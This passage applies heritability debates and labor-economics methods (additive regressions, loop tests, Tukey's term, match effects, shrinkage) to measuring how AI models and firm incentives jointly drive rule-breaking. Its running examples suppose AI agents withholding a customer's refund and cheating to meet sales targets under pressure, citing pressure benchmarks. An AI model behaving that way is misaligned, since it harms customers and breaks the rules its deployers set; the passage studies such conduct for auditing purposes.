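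Lewontin wanted geneticists to measure norms of reaction instead. A norm of reaction gives the trait that one genotype produces in each environment, and is the biological counterpart of an AI model's response function. Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures. Almost every genotype had a different curve, and many of the curves crossed. Researchers can't measure such curves for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments, but they can measure them for AI models.

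The philosopher Elliott Sober wrote about apportioning causal responsibility in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, he defended Lewontin's criticism of using analysis of variance to explain the traits of individuals. Investigators of an AI incident usually have an individual case to explain too. Suppose an agent running on B at Firm 2 withholds one customer's refund. If a hundred other firms changed their AI models, the AI model's share of the variation would change, but the reasons this agent withheld this refund would stay the same.

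### In defense of local answers

Most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, according to the encyclopedia, but Neven Sesardic, the most forceful dissenter, argues that an answer that holds only for one population can still be about causes. Oftedal (2005) agreed with Sesardic on this point in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*. When a user presses a key and the cursor moves, the key press is a cause of the movement, even though it would do nothing with different software. Scientists routinely hold the background fixed and look for what makes a difference against it.

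The additive estimate seems to have a limited but real meaning. When 90% of firms are like Firm 1, moving every firm from A to B would lower the average rate of rule-breaking from 11% to 9%, so the estimate of a 2-point advantage for B is causally correct for that market. It would help a regulator who had to approve one AI model for everyone, or an insurer who covered all the firms, but it would mislead the owner of Firm 2.

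Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, likewise argues that an estimate above zero is evidence of a causal link. That is compatible with the A/B example, but we can't infer from an estimate of zero that there is no causal link. When five firms in six are like Firm 1, the AI model's share is zero even though the choice of model matters at every firm.

Sesardic also argued that results should carry over to populations similar to the original one. Oftedal doubted this because it is hard to tell in advance which environments are similar in the ways that matter. The AI experiments support that doubt. In Li and colleagues' study, violation rates differed greatly between two scenarios that involved nearly the same check.

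Bourrat argues in *Heritability, causal influence and locality* that heritability can have a causal interpretation, but that the relationship between genotype and trait may hold under few conditions beyond those studied. Researchers should therefore consider how widely it holds. For AI, this suggests that anyone who reports a model effect should also report the range of incentives under which it was estimated, and how much the gap between models varied within that range.

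None of this makes the percentages valid when effects are joint. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* shows that in the standard additive case, heritability measures how much the variation would change if genetic differences disappeared. When genotype and environment interact or are correlated, analysis of variance gets that quantity wrong, though researchers can still calculate the effects of particular interventions.

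The correlation also makes it hard to assign blame. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin color, employers discriminate by skin color, and discrimination lowers income. An analysis of variance would show only that economic success is heritable. Suppose, similarly, that firms give B their toughest sales targets because it is unusually persuasive, and it cheats to meet them. *Interpreting Heritability Causally* proposes counting variation as genetic whenever genetic differences started the chain, which would assign the extra cheating to the AI model, though many people would blame the firms. Lynch (2017), in *Heritability and causal reasoning*, argues that judgments about such cases depend partly on ideas of agency and blameworthiness, so experts who agree on every measurement may still disagree about the cause.

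### Named changes from named starting points

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, proposes a definition that avoids most of these problems. The strength of a cause is

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W)$$

where E is the outcome, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a stated alternative and W is everything else, which stays fixed. The definition has no place for a cause's strength in general. Someone has to say what the alternative is and what the background is.

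Northcott illustrates the difference with invented data on plant heights that contain no interaction. Analysis of variance attributes 36 times as much of the variation to fertilizer as to breed. Suppose a farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilizers or a complete switch to the best breed. The fertilizer would add 3 units to the average height and the breed would add 5, so the farmer should choose the breed. With a bigger improvement in fertilizer and a smaller one in breed, the fertilizer would add 7.5 units and the breed 2.5, so the farmer should choose the fertilizer. Even when effects are additive, then, which factor matters more depends on the changes being compared.

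With an interaction, the starting point matters as well. These are the changes in rule-breaking, in percentage points, for every starting point in the A/B example:

| Starting point | Switch AI model only | Switch incentives only | Switch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak pressure | −5 | +10 | +35 |
| B, weak pressure | +5 | +40 | +15 |
| A, strong pressure | +25 | −10 | −15 |
| B, strong pressure | −25 | −40 | −35 |

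An owner who runs B under strong pressure should relax the pressure and keep B. Replacing B as well would give a result 5 points worse than relaxing the pressure alone, because B is the better model when pressure is weak. The additive estimates predict improvements of 10 points from replacing the model, 25 from relaxing the pressure and 35 from doing both. Only the last figure is correct, but because it is the largest of the three, it would lead the owner to replace B.

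The definition also applies to the single withheld refund. Northcott argues, against the common view, that we can assign causal responsibility in an individual case, but that there is no one correct way to divide it. Running B instead of A at the same firm raised the chance of a violation by 25 percentage points, and putting B under strong rather than weak pressure raised it by 40. These figures add up to 65 points, more than the 45% rate itself, because they come from different comparisons and are not shares of a total.

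A firm that makes both changes at once sees only the figure in the last column. To learn what each change would have done alone, it has to run A under strong pressure and B under weak pressure on some of its tasks.

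## Tests of whether model and firm effects add up

Even incomplete records from real firms provide some evidence about whether model and firm effects add up. Labor economists have relied on additivity for decades and have several ways to check it, from simple plots, which are the easiest checks to pass, to a formal test.

### Symmetry and residuals

In the best-known checks, Card, Heining and Kline (*Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality*, 2013) fitted the additive regression to social security records from 1985 to 2009 and concluded that it was a good approximation.

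Their simplest check follows people who change jobs. They sorted workplaces into four groups by how well a worker's colleagues were paid. Between 2002 and 2009, people who moved from the lowest group to the highest gained about 47 log points (hundredths of a log unit), a raise of about 60%, while people who moved the other way lost about 43 log points. In the late 1980s, the gain was 23 and the loss 22. In both periods the gains and losses were roughly equal in log points, as additivity implies.

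If people chose jobs that suited them unusually well, movers in both directions would tend to gain, and the symmetry would break. The same could happen with AI in the A/B example if firms with weak sales pressure replaced model A with B, cutting their rule-breaking from 10% to 5%, while firms with strong pressure replaced B with A, cutting theirs from 45% to 20%. Both switches would reduce rule-breaking, whereas under additivity opposite switches have opposite effects.

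However, the changes can be symmetric even when the interaction is large. Suppose models A and B move between Firm 1 and Firm 2 equally often in each direction. A's rate is 10 points higher at Firm 2 and B's is 40 points higher, so the average change is +25 points for moves to Firm 2 and −25 for moves to Firm 1. These changes are symmetric, although the double difference is 30 points. The check detects only whether models and firms pair up because they fit, and an interaction can matter in other ways.

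Card and colleagues also checked whether the regression fits some pairings of workers and workplaces badly. They divided workers and workplaces into ten groups each by estimated effect, then averaged the residuals (actual pay minus fitted pay) in each of the 100 combinations. Every average was smaller than 1%. The largest were for the lowest-paid workers and the lowest-paying workplaces, where the economists saw small but systematic departures from additivity.

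This check would easily catch A and B. In the additive fit with equal weights, every pairing has a residual of 7.5 points, a quarter of the double difference. But the check would miss interactions unrelated to the estimated effects. For example, if half the AI models in a group respond strongly to pressure and half weakly, their residuals cancel in the average.

Bonhomme and colleagues caution that such diagnostics may not settle whether the effects add up, because later researchers found that the same firms affect pay differently for men and women and for different racial groups. Those researchers let the firm effects differ between groups of workers, and an analyst could do the same for AI by estimating the firm effects separately for each developer's models. In the UK study, irrelevant text raised violations among Anthropic's models and lowered them among Meta's, so firms that supplied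 different amounts of it would rank differently for the two developers' models.

### Why a small rise in R² proves little

Another way to look for interactions is to give every pairing of worker and workplace its own effect, called a match effect, and see how much better the regression fits. When Card and colleagues did this, the adjusted R² started at 90 to 93% and rose by roughly 2 percentage points. The implied standard deviation of the match effects was 6 to 7.5 log points.

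They also noted that worker effects and workplace effects both became more spread out over the period. If the additive form were badly wrong, its fit should have worsened relative to the fit with match effects included, but the gap hardly changed. They therefore treated the match effects as random additions, unrelated to who works where.

Many later studies have used the same comparison to dismiss interactions. Crippa (2025), in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference in Two-Sided Interaction Models*, credits Kline with showing that it can mislead. It can do so because R² counts all the variation in the data, and much of that variation can't reveal an interaction. A worker who never changes employer has only one pairing, and the person effect already fits that worker's average pay, so adding a separate effect for the pairing can't improve the fit.

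In the A/B example, the interaction accounts for 23.7% of the variation. Suppose we add 20 AI models, each run by only one of the two firms, half with a violation rate of 0% and half with a rate of 40%. The additive regression fits all 20 exactly, since each has its own model effect and a single rate to match. With equal weight on all 24 pairings, the regression's R² is 97.5%. Giving every pairing its own effect adds only 2.5 points, about as much as in the German data, even though the double difference between A and B is still 30 points.

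An additive fit with a high R² can still have a large error for one model, even when every model has more than one pairing. The fit to the pressure benchmark of Sehwag and colleagues, for example, had a large error for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Closed loops

Kline looks only at the part of the data where additivity could fail. The data can be drawn as a graph in which each firm is a point and an arrow runs from one firm to another if at least one worker has made that move. Each arrow is labeled with the average change in pay for that move. If effects add up, each firm has a fixed effect on pay, and the change along an arrow is the difference between the two firms' effects. A closed loop ends at the firm where it started, so the changes around it sum to zero.

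Suppose rule-breaking falls by 7 points when AI models move from firm A to firm B, and rises by 4 points when models move from firm B to firm C. If model and firm effects add up, it must rise by 3 points when models move from firm C to firm A.

A loop of moves between firms tests additivity only if different AI models make different moves. A single model that makes every move returns to its starting rate, apart from noise, whether or not the effects are additive. If model A moves from Firm 1 to Firm 2 (+10 points) and model B moves from Firm 2 to Firm 1 (−40 points), additivity implies that the changes sum to zero. They sum to −30 points, which is the double difference with its sign reversed. As before, the result depends on the scale. For models A and C, the changes around the same loop sum to zero in log-odds but not in percentage points.

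The number of independent restrictions is the number of routes minus the number of firms, plus one. If three routes connect four firms without forming a loop, the regression fits every route perfectly, and the data can't provide evidence against additivity. Each further route adds one restriction. If every loop closes, some set of firm effects reproduces all the average changes exactly, so additivity places no other restrictions on those averages.

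Kline applied this to workers in the Italian region of Veneto, using their daily wages in 1999 and 2001. The largest connected set has 73,933 firms, and 197,572 of its workers changed employer between the two years. They took 150,417 different routes, which gives 76,485 restrictions.

No loop closes exactly in noisy data, so Kline compared the regression's squared errors with those that noise alone would produce. The test used the 9,459 routes that belonged to a loop and had been taken by at least two workers, the minimum needed to estimate a route's noise. Weighted by the number of movers, the squared errors summed to 361, compared with about 208 expected under additivity.

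So additivity fails in Veneto, but only moderately. After removing noise, Kline estimates that the additive regression captures about 84% of the variation in pay changes across routes. The typical true change is 14 log points, and the typical error in the additive prediction is 5.5 log points. Kline calls the regression a highly informative though imperfect summary, and judges that noise would hinder predictions of movers' wage changes more than model error would.

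The estimate depends on which routes are included. It is 88% for routes with at least four movers and 72 to 74% when Kline includes routes with one mover, whose noise has to be guessed from the other routes. Adding the routes that belong to no loop, 22% of the total, raises the 74% to 81%. This increase is not evidence for additivity, because the additive model fits those routes perfectly by construction. The R² comparison has the same weakness on a larger scale.

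The 84% may also overstate the support for additivity, because the test averages over everyone who took the same route. Suppose A and B both move from Firm 1 to Firm 2, and their rates rise by 10 and 40 points. The test would treat that 30-point difference as noise. Kline proves more generally that even if firms affect different workers differently, the loops close on average as long as the gains from moving don't affect who moves where. A market in which firms picked AI models at random could therefore pass the test despite large interactions.

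Kline suggests that the loops in Veneto may fail to close because closely linked firms share economic shocks, or because different sorts of workers take different routes. Kline finds the shocks hard to reconcile with evidence that firm effects are stable over time. If the workers differ, firms may have no single ranking. With AI, the models that moved from Firm 1 to Firm 2 might have got worse, as might those that moved from Firm 2 to Firm 3 and those that moved from Firm 3 to Firm 1. A regulator looking for the worst of the three firms would then get a different answer from each comparison.

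### Tukey's single number

Loops can show that effects fail to add up, but not what the interaction looks like. In 1949 the statistician John Tukey proposed describing it with one extra term:

$$y = \alpha + \psi + \beta\alpha\psi$$

This specification is additive when β is zero. The right-hand side equals α + (1 + βα)ψ, so a firm's effect on an AI model is ψ multiplied by 1 + βα. Models more prone to rule-breaking are more sensitive to the firm if β is positive and less sensitive if β is negative.

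In Tukey's own test, the analyst fits the additive regression, multiplies each model's estimated effect by each firm's, and checks whether these products improve the fit. The test requires a complete grid and assumes that noise follows a normal curve with the same spread in every pairing. Rates of rule-breaking don't meet the equal-spread assumption, since a rate near 2% has much less sampling noise than a rate near 50%.

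The problem is worse in wage records, where most pairings of workers and firms are missing and the estimated effects are too noisy to multiply. Crippa's method estimates β without estimating any of these effects. It uses four-cycles, in which two workers have both worked at the same two firms. In an example with AI models and no noise, models G and H have α equal to 2 and 1, the first and second firms have ψ equal to 3 and 1, and β is 0.5.

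| Outcome | First firm (ψ = 3) | Second firm (ψ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| G (α = 2) | 8 | 4 |
| H (α = 1) | 5.5 | 2.5 |

G's outcome at the first firm, for example, is 2 + 3 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 8. Now suppose we know only the four outcomes. Under Tukey's form,

$$1 + \beta y = (1 + \beta\alpha)(1 + \beta\psi)$$

If we multiply this expression for G at the first firm by the one for H at the second, we get a product of four factors, one for each model and one for each firm. The other two pairings give the same four factors, so the two products are equal:

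$$(1 + \beta y_{G1})(1 + \beta y_{H2}) = (1 + \beta y_{H1})(1 + \beta y_{G2})$$

Multiplying out and solving for β gives

$$\beta = -\frac{y_{G1} - y_{H1} - y_{G2} + y_{H2}}{y_{G1}\,y_{H2} - y_{H1}\,y_{G2}}$$

The numerator is the double difference, 8 − 5.5 − 4 + 2.5 = 1, and the denominator is 8 × 2.5 − 5.5 × 4 = −2. The formula returns the correct value, β = 0.5. If the two models had the same α, or the two firms the same ψ, the numerator and denominator would both be zero, and the four outcomes would contain no information about β.

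The same formula gives β = 0.15 for models A and C from the earlier example, whose rates rise from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 36%. C is both more prone and more sensitive than A. Taking the logarithm of 1 + βy removes this interaction, because 1 + βy is the product of a model factor and a firm factor, so its logarithm is a sum. The value of 1 + 0.15y goes from 2.5 to 4 for A and from 4 to 6.4 for C, so strong pressure multiplies it by 1.6 for both. A nonzero β is therefore evidence against additivity on the scale the analyst chose, but the effects may still add on another scale.

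### From one four-cycle to many

With real data, the estimate of β from a single four-cycle is a ratio of two noisy numbers and can take almost any value. Crippa therefore averages the numerators and denominators separately over many four-cycles before dividing. To keep the theory simple, Crippa uses only edge-disjoint cycles, meaning no two share a pairing, although the method can also combine overlapping cycles.

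Swapping G and H in the formula reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator. This doesn't change the result for a single cycle, but if the labels are arbitrary, positive and negative terms cancel when averaged across cycles, leaving a denominator close to zero. The analyst therefore needs a consistent order, such as putting the more able worker and the better-paying firm first.

Nobody observes ability directly, so Crippa ranks workers and firms by something related to it, such as years of schooling for workers and number of employees for firms. Each ranking has to be right more often than wrong. The errors in the two rankings must not offset each other or be concentrated in the cycles with the largest gaps. The analyst can't rank by the outcomes, because noise that raised a worker's pay would also raise that worker's rank. For AI, an auditor could rank the models by an earlier,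 separate audit and the firms by the share of revenue that depends on meeting sales targets.

Crippa tried the method on managers at the World Bank, each of whom designs and supervises development projects in several countries. The outcome is an evaluator's rating of how well a project met its objectives. The data cover 3,385 projects, 697 managers and 127 countries, and Crippa selected 228 edge-disjoint four-cycles from them. Crippa ranked managers by average loan size, since the Bank tends to give larger loans to more capable managers, and ranked countries by an index of how well they manage public investment.

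The estimate of β is −0.196 (90% confidence interval −0.293 to −0.099), which means that a better manager makes less difference in a country where projects already go well. One extra unit of ability raises the rating by one unit in a country with ψ = 0, but by about 0.6 in a country with ψ = 2. If the outcome were rule-breaking and β were negative, the gap between a bad AI model and a good one would narrow at the firms with the worst incentives.

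The evidence against additivity is fairly strong (p = 0.001), but the size of β is less certain. For comparison, Crippa assigned the order within each cycle by coin toss 50,000 times. The resulting estimates ranged from −414 to 1,544, so the method is very unreliable when the ranking is uninformative. The real ranking aligned the cycles better than about 80% of the random ones did, which is limited evidence that loan size and the index carry information. Crippa also left out the controls for year and sector that the original study of these managers had used.

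### Interactions that the test misses

A β of zero doesn't establish additivity. Crippa compares the test to a correlation coefficient, which can be zero for two quantities that are closely related. Consider three invented AI models, D, E and F, in order of how prone they are to rule-breaking:

| Rule-breaking, % | Weak pressure | Strong pressure | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 15 | 10 |
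| E | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| F | 35 | 45 | 10 |

E's rate rises by 20 points more than D's, and F's rises by 20 points less than E's. If half the four-cycles compare D with E and half compare E with F, the double differences average to zero, so the estimate of β is zero. Tukey's original test also misses the interaction, because sensitivity neither rises nor falls overall as the models get worse. An owner who took β = 0 to mean that the effects add up would badly underestimate the effect of strong pressure on E.

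Tukey's form is also more restrictive than it looks. Except in a degenerate case, two AI models with the same rate at one firm must have the same α, and therefore the same rate at every other firm. Real AI models don't behave this way. In the benchmark of Sehwag and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed at almost the same rate without pressure but at very different rates under pressure.

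If a single β described a grid, every pair of models would give the same β apart from noise. The benchmark's results do not fit this. Comparing o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a β of 0.16, while comparing GPT-4o with o3-mini gives −0.04. Pooling the pairs would average opposite patterns together.

With several tasks per pairing, an experimenter knows the sampling noise in each rate and can run a more general test of whether the observed rates differ from the additive fit by more than noise would explain, whatever form the interaction takes. If an audit of 100 independent tasks per pairing returned the rates in the table for D, E and F, a chi-squared test of whether the three rises are equal would give a statistic of 8.7 with 2 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.01).

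The general test has less power than Tukey's when the interaction follows Tukey's form, so it needs far more data to detect the interaction. With six AI models and 20 firms, the general test checks for departures from additivity in 95 independent directions, while Tukey's checks only one. It makes sense to run both tests, and to commit to both before seeing the results.

### Four-cycles and shared errors with AI

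Four-cycles are scarce in wage data because a worker has to leave one employer to join another. Crippa counts about 5,000 cycles among some 750,000 workers in Kline's data. An experimenter can create a four-cycle in an afternoon by running two AI models at two firms. A complete grid of six models and 20 firms contains 2,850 four-cycles, from which one can choose up to 30 such that no two share a model-firm pair.

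With a complete grid, the analyst also doesn't have to assume Tukey's form. Crippa shows that weaker assumptions about the interaction require data on more pairings. If we assume only that outcomes rise with both effects, without specifying how, any two workers must have had an employer in common, and any two employers must have had a worker in common. Any complete grid meets this condition, while almost no labor market comes close to meeting it.

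Crippa's confidence interval assumes that the noise in one pairing is unrelated to the noise in any other. This is plausible for World Bank managers, since one manager's bad luck in one country has little to do with another manager's elsewhere. It is harder to justify for AI models, because all the firms that run a given model run the same trained system. If the developer changes that system without notice, or users discover a phrase that gets it to ignore its instructions, the disturbance affects all of those firms at once.

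Some shared errors cancel in the double difference. Suppose an update raises A's rule-breaking by 4 points everywhere. If the auditor tests all four pairings after the update, the 4 points appear in A's rate at both firms and cancel. But if the auditor tests the low-pressure firms before the update and the high-pressure firms after it, the 4 points appear only in A's high-pressure rate. Every four-cycle that includes A is then off by 4 points in the same direction, and adding more firms does not reduce the error.

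Other shared errors remain even when the auditor tests everything on the same day. For example, a flaw might make A misread one common form of audit notice, so that its rate rises only at firms that send such notices. This interaction is real for this version of A but may disappear with the next patch. If an analyst found it in 200 four-cycles, the same flaw would account for all 200 results.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between the errors in any two four-cycles would make the true standard error with 228 cycles about 3.5 times what the usual formula gives. If the World Bank cycles had been correlated this much, the interval for β would have run from about −0.54 to 0.14, which includes zero. However many cycles the analyst added, they would never give a more precise estimate than 20 independent ones.

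Crippa's theory allows the number of workers to stay fixed while the number of firms grows, which resembles the market for AI models, but it requires independent errors. An auditor can reduce the problem of dependent errors by testing all four pairings of a cycle within the same few days, recording the exact version of each model, and repeating the tests some weeks later. The spread between repetitions gives a more realistic measure of uncertainty than the number of firms does. To support a claim about AI models in general, the analyst should also drop each model in turn and check whether the interaction remains, because five models form only ten pairs and one unusual model appears in four of them.

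## Estimating a separate effect for each model-firm pair

Tukey's term forces every interaction into one pattern, and the general test doesn't tell the owner of any particular firm what to expect. The least restrictive alternative adds a separate term for every pairing:

$$y_{mf} = \mu + \alpha_m + \psi_f + \phi_{mf} + \varepsilon_{mf}$$

Here μ is the overall average and φ is the pairing's match effect, which doesn't change over time. Card and colleagues added match effects to check the fit of the additive regression. Other economists have tried to estimate them and measure how much they matter.

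Suppose there are five AI models and 200 firms, which makes 1,000 possible pairings. The additive specification uses 204 numbers: the overall average, four gaps between AI models and 199 gaps between firms. The other 796 (4 × 199) describe interactions. If every firm has used every model, there are 1,000 averages, just enough to estimate all of these numbers. If each firm has used only two models, there are 400 averages, and the additive terms use up 204, leaving 196 for estimating interactions. If each firm has used only one model, none are left.

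### Good or lucky

Even a complete grid isn't enough to separate the match effects from the others. The equation has 1,206 unknowns (one average, five model effects, 200 firm effects and 1,000 match effects), but there are only 1,000 pairings to estimate them from. Woodcock (2006), in *Match Effects*, describes the difficulty as distinguishing good workers and firms from lucky ones, which do well only because they happen to suit each other.

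The A/B example shows the problem. Both columns below reproduce its four rates exactly:

| Percentage points | Match effects sum to zero | Everything measured from A at Firm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 20 | 10 |
| B's effect minus A's | +10 | −5 |
| Firm 2's effect minus Firm 1's | +25 | +10 |
| Match effect, A at Firm 1 | +7.5 | 0 |
| Match effect, B at Firm 1 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Match effect, A at Firm 2 | −7.5 | 0 |
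| Match effect, B at Firm 2 | +7.5 | +30 |

B is the worse model in the first column and the better one in the second. More runs would make the four rates more precise, but they couldn't show which column gives the right model effect. The analyst has to add a restriction, and the restriction determines what "model effect" means.

### Three ways to restrict the match effects

Woodcock considered three main estimators. In the first two, the analyst begins by adjusting for measured characteristics, such as task difficulty, comparing only runs within the same pairing. Match effects don't vary within a pairing, so they don't affect the adjustment. The analyst then averages the adjusted outcomes for each pairing.

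The fixed estimator treats every effect as an unknown constant and requires the match effects to sum to zero for each AI model and for each firm. In a complete grid, a model's effect is therefore its average over all firms, weighted equally. In wage records, each worker's average covers a different handful of firms, so one worker's match effects can't be compared with another's. Woodcock calculated these estimates but did not report them for this reason.

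The orthogonal estimator requires the match effects to be uncorrelated with the person and firm effects. The analyst fits the additive regression to each pairing's average and treats the remainder as the match effect. This is easy to compute and allows comparisons between workers, but it attributes everything the additive terms can explain to those terms. A firm that has used only one AI model therefore gets a match effect of exactly zero, even if the two suit each other badly.

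The random estimator treats the person, firm and match effects as draws from three distributions, each with a mean of zero and its own variance, and assumes the draws are unrelated. The analyst first estimates the three variances and the variance of the noise, then uses them to work out the most likely split for each pairing. Suppose firm effects have a variance of 75 squared points and match effects have a variance of 25. If a firm has used only one AI model, and the model's rate at that firm is 10 points above its usual rate, the estimator assigns 7.5 points to the firm and 2.5 to the match, ignoring noise. The split depends entirely on the variances, since the firm has no second AI model to check it against.

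The standard form of this estimator also assumes that measured characteristics are unrelated to the random effects. Woodcock's hybrid version avoids that assumption by first adjusting for the characteristics that change over time within pairings, as the other two methods do. The results were almost the same.

Five AI models are too few to estimate the variance of model effects with any confidence, so it makes sense to treat the model effects as constants and only the firm and match effects as random.

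### How the shares changed

Woodcock applied the estimators to earnings records from two US states in the 1990s. The main sample has 5.2 million workers, 476,745 firms and 9.9 million pairings, or about four of every million possible pairings. The random estimator was too slow for a sample that large, so Woodcock ran it on about a tenth of the workers.

| Share of variation in log earnings, % | Additive | Random match effects |
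|---|---|---|
| Person effects | 64 | 46 |
| Firm effects | 16 | 22 |
| Match effects | – | 16 |
| Unexplained | 13 | 9 |

Characteristics that change over time, such as experience, account for the rest. About a quarter of the variation that Woodcock attributed to match effects had been unexplained before, and most of the remainder had been credited to the workers. The additive column uses constants rather than random effects, but Woodcock reports that a random version without match effects gave similar shares, so most of the change comes from adding the match effects.

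The size of the match effects depends heavily on the restriction, though. Their variance was 0.079 with the random estimator but only 0.022 with the orthogonal one, which is small enough that an economist could fairly call them minor. Woodcock prefers the random estimator, partly because it gave a correlation of 0.49 between person and match effects, which makes the orthogonal restriction look implausible.

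That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The random estimator divides each unexplained difference into a person effect and a match effect, in proportion to their variances. For a worker with only one employer, the two estimates therefore always rise and fall together, even if the true effects are unrelated. Workers in the smaller sample averaged fewer than two employers, so the method alone would produce a good part of the correlation.

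Leaving out match effects also distorted the estimated value of experience. The additive regression implied that men with 25 years of experience earn 118% more than new entrants, while the within-pairing comparison implied 68%. Measured in logarithms, the first figure is 50% too high, although a revision of *Match Effects* (Woodcock 2007) lowered the largest such error to 30%. A likely reason is that people find jobs that suit them better as their careers go on, and the additive regression includes the resulting pay gains in its estimate of the value of experience. Sørensen and Vejlin (2009) also found, using 24 years of Danish records, that match effects matter and change the estimated returns to experience.

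The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose firms gradually drop an AI model wherever it behaves badly. Its older deployments will then break rules less often than its newer ones, and an additive regression that includes deployment age will make agents appear to become more honest with time.

### Shrinkage

With 1,000 match effects to estimate, some will look large by chance. The random estimator corrects for this by shrinking each estimate toward zero by an amount that depends on how noisy that estimate is.

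Suppose the true match effects have a variance of 25 squared points, so a typical one is about 5 points. One pairing has a rate of rule-breaking near 20%, and its estimated match effect is 7.5 points. For simplicity, treat the model and firm effects as known. A 20% rate measured over n independent runs has a noise variance of 20 × 80 / n = 1,600/n, and the shrunken estimate is

$$7.5 \times \frac{25}{25 + 1600/n}$$

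After 20 runs, the noise variance is 80, so the estimator keeps 25/105 of the 7.5 points, or about 1.8 points. After 500 runs, the noise variance is 3.2, and the estimator keeps 25/28.2 of them, or about 6.6 points.

| Runs | Share kept, % | Shrunken match effect, points | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 64 | 50 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 61 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
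| 500 | 89 | 6.6 | 1.7 |

The equations that Woodcock solves produce this shrinkage by adding the ratio of the two variances, here 1,600/25 = 64, to the number of runs. This has the same effect as adding 64 imaginary runs in which the pairing behaves exactly as the additive terms predict. If the match variance were infinite, there would be no imaginary runs and no shrinkage.

The variance of the true match effects, 25 in this example, also has to be estimated from the data. If every pairing has 100 runs, noise alone gives the estimated match effects a variance of about 16. If the estimates have an observed variance of 41, the remaining 25 must come from true match effects. Woodcock used restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method that also works when some pairings have far more observations than others.

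Shrinkage matters most to someone looking for the worst cases. Suppose a regulator tests all 1,000 pairings 20 times each and investigates every one with an estimated match effect above 15 points. If the true effects follow a normal curve, about 70 pairings will qualify, but only one or two will have a true match effect that large.

But shrinkage can hide a real problem. A pairing with a true match effect of 15 points would get a shrunken estimate of about 3.6 after 20 runs, which could look harmless. The regulator should test such a pairing more, since the remaining uncertainty is larger than the estimate. The method also assumes that very large match effects are as rare as a normal curve implies. If a few pairings are far worse than the rest, it will shrink their estimates too much.

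### Teachers and schools

Wages are an indirect measure of how well a worker and a firm suit each other, because they also depend on bargaining. Jackson (2013), in *Match Quality, Worker Productivity, and Worker Mobility*, avoided this problem by studying teachers, whose output he measured by their students' test scores. He asked whether a teacher who is good at one school would be as good at another.

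An earlier draft, Jackson (2010), describes the design. The data are 1.37 million yearly student records for third to fifth graders at 1,545 North Carolina schools from 1995 to 2006. Jackson compared each student's score with the previous year's and adjusted for factors such as parents' education and class size.

Jackson first followed teachers who changed schools. After allowing for differences between schools, their students' math scores were about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher in the two years after the move than in the year before it. Gains for movers in both directions suggest match effects, by the same logic as the symmetry check on German wages. Teaching didn't get noticeably worse just before the move, so a bad final year doesn't explain the improvement. Reading scores didn't improve comparably, though this kind of check can miss match effects.

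Jackson then estimated the match effects with a version of Woodcock's hybrid method. The first step gave every pairing of teacher and school its own effect, and the second split those effects into teacher, school and match components. These are the draft's estimates, in standard deviations of student scores:

| | Teacher effects, no match term | Teacher effects, with match term | Match effects |
|---|---|---|---|
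| Math | 0.190 | 0.141 | 0.130 |
| Reading | 0.111 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

About a quarter of apparent teacher quality was therefore due to the match, in both the draft and the published article. In the published article, match effects had two-thirds the explanatory power of teacher effects, a lower ratio than in the draft. The quarter is measured in standard deviations. The draft's teacher effects in math shrank by 45% when measured by variance, as in Woodcock's shares.

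In the draft, Jackson adds that teacher effects and match effects had a correlation of about 0.8, and infers that a teacher's results at one school may only weakly predict their results at another. The correlation has the same flaw as Woodcock's, since the estimator can't separate the two effects for teachers who never moved. But the main finding still suggests that a school district takes a risk if it moves its best teachers to struggling schools and expects them to do equally well there. A firm takes the same risk if it chooses an AI model by its record at other firms.

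### Firms choose their pairings

The main objection to all these estimates is that nobody assigned the pairings. Workers leave or lose jobs that don't suit them. In Jackson's draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in the match effect lowered a teacher's chance of leaving the school the next year by about 5 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The pairings that last long enough to provide good data are therefore not a fair sample of all possible pairings.

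Borovičková and Shimer build this selection into their model of the labor market. Every worker is equally likely to meet every firm, but a meeting is more likely to lead to a job when the two suit each other. Wage records include only the meetings that led to jobs, and Borovičková and Shimer prove that the standard empirical methods can't detect the selection.

Incentives are part of how managers and firms select each other. Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues (2015), in *Matching Firms, Managers, and Incentives*, surveyed 603 Italian service-sector executives and linked their answers to pay records and company accounts. Firms that tied pay, promotion and dismissal more closely to performance attracted managers who were more talented and more willing to take risks. Family-owned firms offered weaker incentives than firms with many shareholders, possibly because the families wanted to keep control.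 In the model the paper tests, the contract, the pairing and which firms stay in business all depend on one another. Bandiera and colleagues say their data can't identify causes directly.

If firms with steep targets attract risk-takers, we can't learn from their managers how a cautious manager would have behaved there. This makes it hard to interpret a match effect as a response to incentives.

Selection can distort both the average match effect and its variance. Suppose an AI model's true match effects average zero and have a variance of 25, and every firm tries the model but drops it if the match effect is above zero. Among the firms that keep it, the average match effect is −4 points and the variance is only 9. The model looks 4 points safer than it is, and match effects look less important than they are. An auditor who used 9 instead of 25 would also shrink estimates too much, cutting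 an estimate of 7.5 points to 0.8 after 20 runs.

Selection can even favor the less predictable model. If a second AI model has the same average rate but match effects that are typically twice as large, the firms that keep it will see rates 8 points below its true average. It will look 4 points safer than the first model, even though a firm choosing between them at random could expect the same rate from either.

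The bias can also go the other way. Firms usually learn their sales figures before their rates of misconduct, so the firms that keep an AI model may be the ones where it sells more by cheating.

Woodcock partly addresses this by adding match effects to the regression, so that switches can depend on how well a worker and a firm suit each other without biasing the other estimates. The additive regression left about 29% of the average pay rise from moving directly between jobs unexplained, while the random estimator left about 1%. However, the random estimator assumes that match effects average zero among the pairings in the data, and selection makes that assumption false. A model with an average match effect of −4 at the firms that kept it will get a model effect that is too low.

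### Assigning AI models at random

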